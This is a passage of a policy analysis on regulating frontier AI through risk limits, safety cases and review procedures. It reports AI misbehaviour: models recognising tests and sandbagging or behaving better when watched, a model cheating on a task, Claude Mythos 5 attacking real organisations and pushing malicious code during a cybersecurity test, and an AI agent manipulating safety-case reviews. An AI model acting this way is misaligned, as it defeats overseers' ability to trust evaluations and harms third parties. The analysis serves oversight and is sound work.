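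That approach depends on someone having chosen a limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found in December 2025 that no company had stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. xAI had named a severity for misuse, "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages", but no probability. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies also often leave out the safety margin that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. This margin should allow for abilities that tests miss, improvements to the model after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around.

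Unreliable estimates don't justify doing without a number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials either. Someone still had to decide whether to launch, using rough and disputed expert judgement.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British nuclear regulators rely less on numbers. An operator has to keep reducing risk until any further reduction would be disproportionately expensive, a standard known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, preventing an average of $50 million of damage a year. A developer would have to install it if it cost $50 million a year, and probably if it cost $100 million, but not if it cost $5 billion.

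*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued for a similar standard of reasonableness for the systems that the EU classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or policing. The European Commission's draft had required developers to reduce risk "as far as possible", apparently whatever the cost. The EU had already applied this requirement to medical devices, and the bodies that certify them reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk". Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's version, which would have made companies justify openly where they stopped reducing risk.

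Requiring risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) has a serious weakness for frontier models. If nobody knows how to make a model safer, no further reduction is practicable, and the model passes however dangerous it is. British nuclear regulation avoids this by combining ALARP with two risk thresholds. A member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, and ALARP applies between the two.

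Combining an upper limit on risk with a requirement to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) looks like the best approach for a default-halt rule. The limit would stop a dangerous model even when no better safeguard exists, and ALARP would give developers a reason to reduce risk below the limit.

### No worse than what already exists

A regulator could instead compare a new system with existing ones. European transport rules require a new system to add no more risk than the current state of the art, and safety cases for self-driving cars commonly claim that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

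AI companies make a similar comparison when they argue from marginal risk, as Anthropic's policy allows. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies use many baselines, including human performance, their own previous models and competitors' models. If the baseline moves with each release, the total risk can rise without anyone noticing. For example, if regulators treated a 10 per cent increase over the previous model as negligible, 20 such releases would raise the risk to 6.7 times its starting level.

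A fixed baseline would prevent this. A reviewer could ask, for example, how much a model adds to what a determined person could do in 2022 with a search engine and a library. But that comparison gets harder once models can do things that no earlier tool or person could. A fixed baseline also accepts the risk that existed at the time, which may already have been too high.

### Words instead of numbers

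Many of lawmakers' and companies' AI standards are written in words rather than numbers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, and OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. Sanders and Casar's bill summary calls for "clear rules and model review processes" without specifying how safe a model must be. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would weigh catastrophic risk against expected benefits, also without a numerical standard.

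Verbal standards are easier to agree on than numerical ones, and they work reasonably well when reviewers share long experience of what counts as acceptable. Reviewers of frontier models don't have that experience yet. One reviewer could take "acceptable" to mean a risk of 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10 million, even if both applied the law in good faith.

The standard "beyond reasonable doubt", which Wasil mentioned in 2023, sets only the required confidence, so a law that used it would still have to define a safe model. Courts don't assign the standard a probability. If reviewers took it to mean 99 per cent confidence, up to one in 100 approved models could be unsafe, which is far too many if an unsafe model might start a pandemic.

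### Dividing a yearly limit among models

A numerical limit must also specify whether it covers each model or all models combined. Suppose a country accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that frontier models will cause a catastrophe. If 20 models share this limit equally, each may contribute 5 in a million. If the country instead allowed 1 in 10,000 for each model, the total could reach 1 in 500 a year, or about a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe over 20 years.

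Someone would have to decide who gets shares of the risk limit. If companies release more models, each share shrinks, unless the regulator has kept part of the limit in reserve. Equal shares also allow a model used by a few laboratories as much risk as one used by a billion people.

Adding up the shares gives only an approximate total. The sum is too high if one trick defeats the safeguards on all 20 models, because it counts the same disaster 20 times. It also leaves out any harm that agents built on different models could do together but not alone, which would make the true total higher.

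### What clean tests can show

A developer might try to show that it meets its share by testing the model many times. Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no dangerous answers in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

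The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small values of *p* the bound is roughly 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials with no dangerous answer, the developer has shown only that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. One dangerous answer would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

| Rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
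| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 5 in a million | 600,000 | 920,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million |

Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes about 50 per cent more trials, whereas making the risk limit ten times lower takes ten times as many. A legislature can therefore require high confidence with relatively few extra trials, but if it sets a very low limit, testing may be unable to show that a system meets it. Computers could run 600,000 trials, but it would be hard to make the trials independent. If testers reword the same question 600,000 times, they learn little more than they would from a few hundred versions.

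The rate of dangerous answers is also different from the yearly chance of a catastrophe. In another made-up example, ten capable people a year ask a model for help with a weapon, and 1 per cent of those who get an answer go on to cause a catastrophe. If each person asks once and the model answers 0.1 per cent of the time, the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, which is 20 times one model's share. If each person asks 100 times, each person's chance of getting an answer rises to almost 10 per cent and the yearly risk to about 1 in 100. The developer therefore needs both test results and an argument about who will attack the model and how often.

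### When the argument itself may be wrong

Any such argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. The total risk has two parts:

total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is unsound × risk if it is unsound)

Suppose a safety argument has a 1 per cent chance of being unsound, and that the model would then have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. The risk of a catastrophe that year from an unsound argument alone is 1 in 10,000.

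| Yearly risk according to the argument | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.9 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.99 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1.01 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.00 in 10,000 |

The total never falls below about 1 in 10,000, however low the developer's own figure is. That minimum is 20 times the share of 5 in a million and 1,000 times Buhl and colleagues' example limit.

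Assuming a 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cited a statistical estimate that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 per cent of papers if they all checked papers as closely as the top journals do. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong.

They also examined the safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Some people feared that the collider might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth, and physicists put the chance below 2 in a billion a year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a flaw that experts had missed. The report had treated the Earth's survival as evidence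 of safety, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Correcting the flaw made the estimated risk even lower.

AI safety arguments may well be less reliable. Barrett and colleagues examined a small fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven parts that all had to hold. A reviewer had to be 99.3 per cent confident in each part to be 95 per cent confident in the fragment. They expected this to be very hard, and harder still for a complete case. If 95 per cent were the best anyone could do and the other figure stayed at 1 per cent, the floor would be 1 in 2,000.

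The risk if the argument is unsound is the hardest number to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admitted that nobody has much idea what it is. Putting it at 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent would give a floor of 1 in a million. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every step of an argument and still reach estimates of the total risk that differ a hundredfold.

When a risk is estimated at one in a billion, a mistake is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher, because almany other value is higher. A mistake in a moderate estimate could just as easily go the other way. Ord and colleagues answered the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. They argued that nobody knows of any way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous. People can, however,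 describe how a frontier model might cause a catastrophe.

A legislature should therefore be wary of writing a risk limit of 1 in 10 million into law. Reviewers will probably have to refuse every model whose safety case rests on a single argument, unless they ignore the chance that the argument is wrong and approve models based on estimates nobody should believe. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist citing probabilities below 10^−40 in a discussion of collider safety, and warns that an estimate this low is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. The law could at least require developers to include the chance of a flawed argument in their estimates.

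### Combining several arguments

Developers can lower the floor by making more than one independent argument. Suppose a developer has two, perhaps that the model lacks a dangerous ability and that safeguards would stop anyone from using that ability, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being unsound. The chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000. If the risk in that case is still 1 per cent, the floor drops from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, which is within a share of 5 in a million.

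Physicists did something like this for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any tiny black hole it produced would evaporate almost at once. In case that was wrong, they added other arguments. One was that a black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues thought the added arguments made the safety report much stronger, though they still wanted further analysis before the collider ran.

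The improvement depends on the arguments being independent. Suppose that 0.1 percentage points of each argument's 1 per cent chance of failure come from a flaw they share, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Both arguments then fail together about 11 times in 10,000, and the floor rises to 11 in a million, more than twice the model's share. A third or fourth argument with the same flaw would hardly lower the floor. Reviewers should therefore look for shared assumptions before counting a developer's arguments.

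A regulator can also reduce the harm that follows when an argument fails. If a small release and a quick way to withdraw the model cut the risk after such a failure from 1 per cent to 0.02 per cent, even a single argument with a 1 per cent chance of being unsound would leave a minimum risk of 2 in a million. Developers can't offer this protection for open-weight models.

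## Building the safety case

A developer that has to meet a risk limit can use a safety case to argue that it does. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components. The objective is what the developer must show, such as a limit on the yearly risk. The scope is the conditions under which the claim holds. The evidence consists of test results, records and forecasts. The arguments explain why this evidence is enough to meet the objective, and test results without that explanation are not a safety case. The method suits a default-halt rule because reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

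This section uses an invented model called Heron as its example. Heron's developer wants to sell online access to it as an assistant for programmers and laboratory scientists. A full safety case would cover many dangers, but this one covers only the danger that Heron helps someone carry out a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people.

### Objective and scope

The developer begins with an objective precise enough for someone to prove it wrong. For Heron, the yearly risk of such an attack must not exceed 5 in a million, including the chance that the safety case is mistaken. This is one model's share of the national limit in the earlier example.

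The case covers one version of Heron, running on the developer's own computers for one year. Heron can search the web but can't operate laboratory equipment, and the developer checks every customer's identity. Any change to these conditions requires a new or revised case. Models also tend to become more capable after release, as users find better prompts and connect them to other software. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case leaves a margin for a year of such improvements. Once the improvements exceed that margin, the developer must write a new case.

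A vague scope can make a safety case impossible to judge. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. Six outside researchers reviewed it, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The case didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with tools and long-term memory.

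### Four kinds of argument

The developer then breaks the main claim into smaller ones. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends listing specific unacceptable outcomes, then asking how each part of the system could cause one by itself, and then how several parts could cause one together. The last step matters because a company may run millions of copies of a model at once, and copies that are harmless individually might do damage together.

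Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four types, which they illustrate with a robber who might steal a diamond.

| Type | Why the robber won't steal the diamond | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | He is an infant | The model lacks the skills to cause the harm, and will go on lacking them for as long as the case lasts |
| Control | He is in jail | Neither the model nor its users can get around the safeguards |
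| Trustworthiness | He does not steal | The model behaves well in reliable tests and will keep doing so in real use |
| Deference | The head of the security firm vouches for the diamond's safety | AI advisers judge safety at least as well as human experts do, and report honestly |

They expected developers to move down this list as models become more powerful. A weak model needs only the first argument, but a very capable one may produce work that people can no longer check for themselves.

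An inability argument usually relies on proxy tasks, since testers can't safely ask a model to build a weapon. They choose easier tasks that anyone able to build one could also do, such as answering questions about the biology involved. If the model fails, they train it on correct solutions and test it again, in case it has a skill that ordinary prompting didn't bring out. A model that still fails probably lacks the skill, but it might know a different method from the one in the solutions, and a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. Clymer and colleagues acknowledged that researchers don't yet understand well when this approach works.

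### The case for Heron

Heron's developer uses an inability argument backed up by a control argument.

- **Main claim: the yearly risk that Heron helps cause such an attack is at most 5 in a million.**
  - **1. Heron can't give an attacker enough help.**
    - 1.1 The developer has identified the main ways to use Heron in an attack. *Evidence:* a report by biologists and security experts.
    - 1.2 A model that can't do the proxy tasks can't help with any of them. *Evidence:* an expert comparison of the tasks with the real work.
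    - 1.3 Heron can't do the proxy tasks. *Evidence:* it failed them, even after further training on correct solutions. **(Weakest link)**
    - 1.4 Heron won't gain the ability within a year. *Evidence:* it also failed much easier versions of the tasks.
  - **2. If Heron could help, the safeguards would stop it.**
    - 2.1 Thieves can't copy the parameters. *Evidence:* an outside security audit.
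    - 2.2 Attackers can't get dangerous answers past the safeguards. *Evidence:* outside testers tried and failed.
  - **3. No single flaw would defeat both arguments.** *Evidence:* a review of the assumptions they share.

Suppose that four people a year get past the identity checks and try to use Heron for an attack, and that each would have a 1 per cent chance of success with its full help. If arguments 1 and 2 were both wrong, the yearly risk would be about 4 per cent. Suppose also that each argument has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and there is no risk as long as one of them holds. If their chances of being wrong are independent, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are wrong, and the total yearly risk is about 4 in a million, which is within Heron's limit.

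Heron's risk is below the limit only because of the identity checks. If ten would-be attackers a year could use Heron instead of four, the risk would be almost 10 in a million, about twice the limit. The approval should therefore require the developer to keep the checks.

Claim 1.3 is the weakest because Heron may have been able to do the tasks but recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The same flaw could undermine claim 2.2. If the safeguards rely partly on Heron refusing dangerous requests, it might refuse them in a test and then answer them in real use. Suppose this shared flaw accounts for 0.1 percentage points of each argument's 1 per cent chance of being wrong. The total risk then rises to about 43 in a million, more than eight times the limit, so claim 3 is false.

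The developer can fix this by testing the safeguards on the assumption that Heron would help an attacker. Testers would make Heron answer every request, then check whether separate filters still caught the dangerous answers. Claim 2.2 would then no longer depend on how Heron behaves in a test. The 1 per cent figures would still be guesses, and a reviewer who put them at 2 per cent would calculate four times the risk.

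### Looking for reasons the case is wrong

The developer should record every assumption and every known reason to doubt a claim, which safety engineers call a defeater. It must either answer each defeater or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Writing this down can improve people's thinking. Clymer expected most of the value of safety cases to come from that improvement, according to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a discussion of researchers' views. The discussion also warns that people who set out to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for evidence that it isn't.

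Clymer and colleagues would therefore have an independent team write a "risk case" opposing the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. That history is a reason for caution about the format, but it doesn't show that an opposing team is a bad idea.

In its safety case, Google DeepMind argued that an AI could cause severe harm by scheming only if it could act covertly as well as the best humans and understood its own situation. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro met neither condition. The review of the case found that this argument relied on the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm.

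The reviewers looked for counterexamples to this premise. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both incidents happened without anyone having to hide anything, because someone had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed. Neither involved a scheming AI, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample to the premise about people.

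They also judged the test results to be moderately good evidence that Gemini performed poorly on the chosen tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use. The company hadn't ruled out sandbagging, and the tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range of tasks.

The review took about four person-months, and the reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind. They praised the case as unusually explicit but couldn't tell whether the company had used it in any decision. They still judged it by the standards for a real deployment decision, which may be harsh on a research exercise but is the right test for anyone who wants to base a law on safety cases.

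### Inability arguments in late 2026

Inability arguments are the easiest to make, but they stop working once a model has the dangerous ability. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues expected them to fail for any AI that could automate half of all cognitive work, because it would probably have some dangerous skills. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* concludes from the incident involving an OpenAI agent and Hugging Face that these arguments will probably no longer be viable for the most capable systems. An inability argument can still work for a less capable model, or for a particular danger that needs skills the model clearly lacks.

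### When models recognise tests

Inability and trustworthiness arguments both depend on tests, which are less informative if the model knows it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model which were which. They calculated how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. The models scored between 76 and 89 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

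That experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they behave differently as a result. Other evidence suggests that some do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which researchers altered a model's reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they suppressed thoughts about being tested, and less often when they added them.

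peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that was easy to cheat on. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. When one extra line told it that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice called it very tentative, but the difference is large.

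Developers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested, so Anthropic also looks for signs of suspicion inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic published little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, which is what a reviewer would most need to know.

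A reviewer can't apply a fixed correction to the results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers changed models' awareness of tests. The size and direction of the effect on safety-related behaviour varied between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

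Passing a safety test can be much weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 9 of them and passes every safe model. A model that passes then has about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models recognise the test 80 per cent of the time and behave well whenever they do, the test catches only about 2 of them. A model that passes then has about an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous, only slightly lower than the 10 per cent chance before the test.

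When a model believes it is being tested, a bad result is still stronger evidence than a good one. In the summer of 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity test. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside its task that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it tried to get malicious code into a real developer's software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that the model often decided, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat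 such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real. A developer therefore shouldn't be able to dismiss a bad result on the grounds that the model believed it was in a test.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement may come from better training or from the models being more aware that they are being tested. If two organisations with good access to the models can't agree, a reviewer shouldn't give much weight to good behaviour in tests alone. A safety case should at least include an estimate of how the model's behaviour changes when it believes the situation is real.

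### Safeguards, trust and AI advisers

As inability arguments fail, control arguments become more important, because they can work even if a model is capable and badly behaved. The developer assumes that the model or its users will try their best to cause harm, and must show that the safeguards would stop them. Monitoring is often one of those safeguards, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

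Trustworthiness arguments are harder to make. A failure may be too rare to appear in testing but common enough to happen in millions of real uses, and even 3,000 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Real use also differs from the tests, sometimes in ways that the model can detect. Clymer and colleagues hoped that developers might eventually read a model's beliefs from its internal workings and check whether it believes its own actions are harmless, but they thought this could require substantial research progress. AISI still describes alignment as unsolved, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* found no published case showing that a model is safe in every setting because it is aligned.

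A deference argument has the same problem, because it requires first showing that the AI advisers are trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues suggested working in small steps, with trusted models helping to develop and check slightly stronger ones. Each step would still need a good argument, and an early mistake could carry through to every later step.

AI can also influence a safety case without a formal role as an adviser, because companies increasingly use it to draft documents and analyse evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* points out that an AI agent inside a company could manipulate this process, for example by making a case too complicated for the decision-maker to follow. The paper recommends that the case explain how far people can trust any material that the assessed system helped to produce. A reviewer should go further and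 not count a model's opinion of its own safety as independent evidence.

### What safety engineers would change

Some weaknesses in AI safety cases come from how developers write them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by three researchers in York, compares published AI cases and templates with practice in established industries. One template gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough.

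The researchers think AI safety cases rely too heavily on tests of the finished system, so they sketch an alternative that covers scheming and help with making weapons. For each danger, the developer gives evidence from development, deployment and the period after release. To reduce the weapons risk, the developer might look at what the model could learn about weapons from its training data, train it to refuse dangerous requests, and add further protection because that training is imperfect. The developer then records the remaining risk and who has accepted it. The sketch shows how to organise a better case, but the researchers didn't test it on a real model. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that even in established industries there is little empirical evidence that safety cases improve safety, although most practitioners think they do.

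Companies that build products on frontier models also need safety cases of their own. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* explores this through an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp wants to write the robots' software with an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the company's safety experts and its decision-maker, and tried to reuse Google DeepMind's published safety case.

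They couldn't reuse Google DeepMind's safety case, for three reasons. The case applied only inside Google and assumed Google's own oversight. It ruled out only severe harm, which the team took to mean losses above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. It also had unresolved defeaters. Although Google DeepMind had presented the case as an inability argument, it partly depended on safeguards.

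The team narrowed the proposal to a coding agent for product developers and added new controls, such as monitoring the code and ways for the robots to cope with harmful code that got through. They still couldn't justify using the agent, so they changed the decision to whether RobotCorp should invest in developing the controls and gathering evidence. Their draft had a target of 1 in 10,000 but no calculation to support it, and many of its 18 listed defeaters remained open. Because the exercise was fictional and the team had no real evidence about the controls, it doesn't show that a real company would fail, but it does show that a customer may learn very little from a model's approval for its developer's own use.

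The same paper proposes a check on decision-makers. They would write down what they understand about the case, what they are taking on trust, and whether any gap in their knowledge could change the decision. They might also have to defend the case without help from AI, or predict what would happen if one piece of evidence turned out to be wrong. The team designed such tests but hasn't tried them yet.

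### A case for a training run

A safety case for training has to be about a plan rather than a finished model, and it needs to cover only what could go wrong during the run, such as theft of the parameters or the model escaping from the developer's computers. The next table compares the safety cases for training and releasing Heron.

| | Training case | Release case |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer describes | The data, the computers, the maximum amount of computation and the planned tests | The finished model, its safeguards and its customers |
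| Main claim | The run will stay contained, and the developer will notice danger early enough to stop | Customers' use of the model will keep risk below the limit |
| Main evidence | Security audits, results from earlier and smaller models, forecasts | Tests of the finished model and its safeguards |
| Weakest link | The forecasts, and whether the tests will give enough warning | Whether behaviour in tests matches behaviour in real use |
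| When the approval lapses | When the run departs from the plan, or a checkpoint does much better than forecast | When the model, its safeguards or its uses change substantially |

Much of the training case consists of commitments. Heron's developer might promise to test a checkpoint after every tenth of the planned computation, and to stop if the model can do more than a set share of the proxy tasks. To justify this plan, it has to show that Heron is unlikely to go from harmless to dangerous between two checkpoints. Results from earlier models can help, but a new training method could make them a poor guide. The developer can compensate with more frequent tests, or with security strong enough to contain a model more capable than forecast.

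A training method that guaranteed a safe result would be much better evidence. *Affirmative safety* suggested that regulators could ask for systems safe by design, with mathematical proofs about how they will behave. But it found few formal guarantees for frontier systems, so a law requiring such a guarantee before training would probably stop every run.

Clymer and colleagues wrote their method for deployment decisions. They say only that developers could adapt it to decisions about further training. Buhl and colleagues recommend starting the safety case during design. An early draft can show where evidence will be missing, and prompt the developer to filter dangerous material out of the training data while that is still possible. Nuclear regulators often comment on drafts well before they decide on a licence.

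*Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects to a separate safety case for the initial training stage, because this would separate decisions that affect one another. A default-halt rule can avoid this by requiring a single case that the developer extends and the reviewer approves stage by stage. The reviewer could then compare the developer's forecasts with the results at each checkpoint, and require a larger safety margin if the forecasts had been too low.

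## Reviewing a case and checking compliance

Suppose Heron's developer has finished its safety case and wants to release the model. A default-halt rule needs a procedure for reviewing the case and deciding whether to allow the release, and a way to catch developers who never submit a case. The legislature can make each step stricter or more lenient.

| Step | Stricter version | More lenient version |
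|---|---|---|
| Submission | The developer files drafts from the planning stage, so the reviewer can ask for missing evidence while there is time to collect it | The developer files once, when the case is finished, and spends nothing on reviews of models it abandons |
| Access to evidence | The reviewer can demand any record and question any employee, so the developer can't submit only favourable results | The reviewer reads what the developer submits, so fewer secrets can leak |
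| Challenge | A second team looks for reasons to refuse, and the developer must answer them | One team does the whole review, which is faster and takes fewer experts |
| Decision | A case with a serious gap fails, so developers have a reason to get it right the first time | The reviewer can send the case back for repair, so a safe model isn't lost to a badly written case |
| Conditions | The approval covers only listed uses and safeguards, which are the ones the evidence supports | The approval is general, so the developer can add features without asking |
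| Appeal | Work stays halted until a court rules, so the public doesn't bear the risk in the meantime | Work goes on during the appeal, so a wrongful refusal costs the developer less |
| Expiry | The approval lapses on a set date, or earlier if the model changes substantially | The approval lasts until someone finds a problem, so customers don't lose a service because of a late renewal |

It is better to keep work halted during an appeal, because every refused developer would appeal if work could continue. A court that finds a refusal unreasonable should normally send the case back to the reviewer, because otherwise the judge has to decide whether the model is safe.

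The lenient version looks better for the decision itself. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

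That lack of reports was informative only because Anthropic had already released the model. A reviewer deciding before release would not have had this evidence, so the case as first written might well have failed under a default-halt rule. Sending it back with a list of faults would have let Anthropic run a better survey and add other evidence.

Outside testers can find new vulnerabilities in a developer's safety systems within weeks. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks on OpenAI's. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies, according to METR's *Updates*. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. It now monitors all such runs for its most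 capable models, as it reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

### Who reviews, and who pays

A regulator can compel developers to hand over evidence, and it answers to the public. But it may struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and a government that dislikes the rule can leave the regulator's posts empty. Licensed private verifiers, which the FRONTIER Act would use, can probably hire faster. If developers choose and pay their own verifiers, though, a strict verifier will lose clients to a lenient one. A court is independent of both the company and the regulator. But it relies on the evidence that the parties bring, and few judges could tell whether a proxy task is well chosen, so courts are better suited to hearing appeals than to making first decisions.

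It is probably best for the regulator to assign private verifiers to cases and make the final decision itself. Developers would pay into a common fund, so that no verifier depends on the goodwill of the developer it reviews. Funding reviews from taxes would make the regulator less dependent on the industry, but a budget cut would then delay reviews and keep development halted for longer.

Reviews would be cheap compared with training frontier models. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case took about four person-months and covered one danger. If a full case covers five dangers and a second team repeats the work, each review would take 40 person-months, and 20 models a year would need about 67 full-time reviewers. At $500,000 each, they would cost about $33 million a year, less than half the roughly $71 million in commitments METR raised in six months. Finding 67 people who know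 enough and don't already work for a developer would be harder than raising the money.

Even a reviewer that takes no fees can depend on the companies it reviews. METR has received access and free use of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It can do much of its work only if companies give it access, and a company that dislikes one review can refuse the next. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer. A legal right of access would make reviewers much less dependent on companies' goodwill.

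### Deadlines and silence

Developers have good reasons to want a fixed deadline for review, because delay is expensive and a regulator without one can end a project by never deciding. But a rushed reviewer may approve a case they haven't understood, or refuse a good one to be safe. A deadline also doesn't give the regulator enough staff to meet it, as the EPA's record with new chemicals shows.

Whatever the deadline, a case the agency hasn't decided by then has to count as refused, as it does under current US drug and chemical laws. Otherwise developers could gain by submitting cases too long for the agency to read in time. Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, a developer could go ahead once the time ran out, even if the agency had done nothing, unless the law also required explicit approval.

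A legislature can put pressure on a slow reviewer without allowing the model to go ahead unapproved. It could make the reviewer refund the fee, as US chemicals law normally does, or let the developer ask a court to order the reviewer to decide, though not to approve, by a certain date.

### Evaluators inside the companies

After approval, someone has to notice if the developer breaks a condition or changes the model. An inspector who visits once a year could easily miss a new version that staff have been using for months. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, are more likely to notice it.

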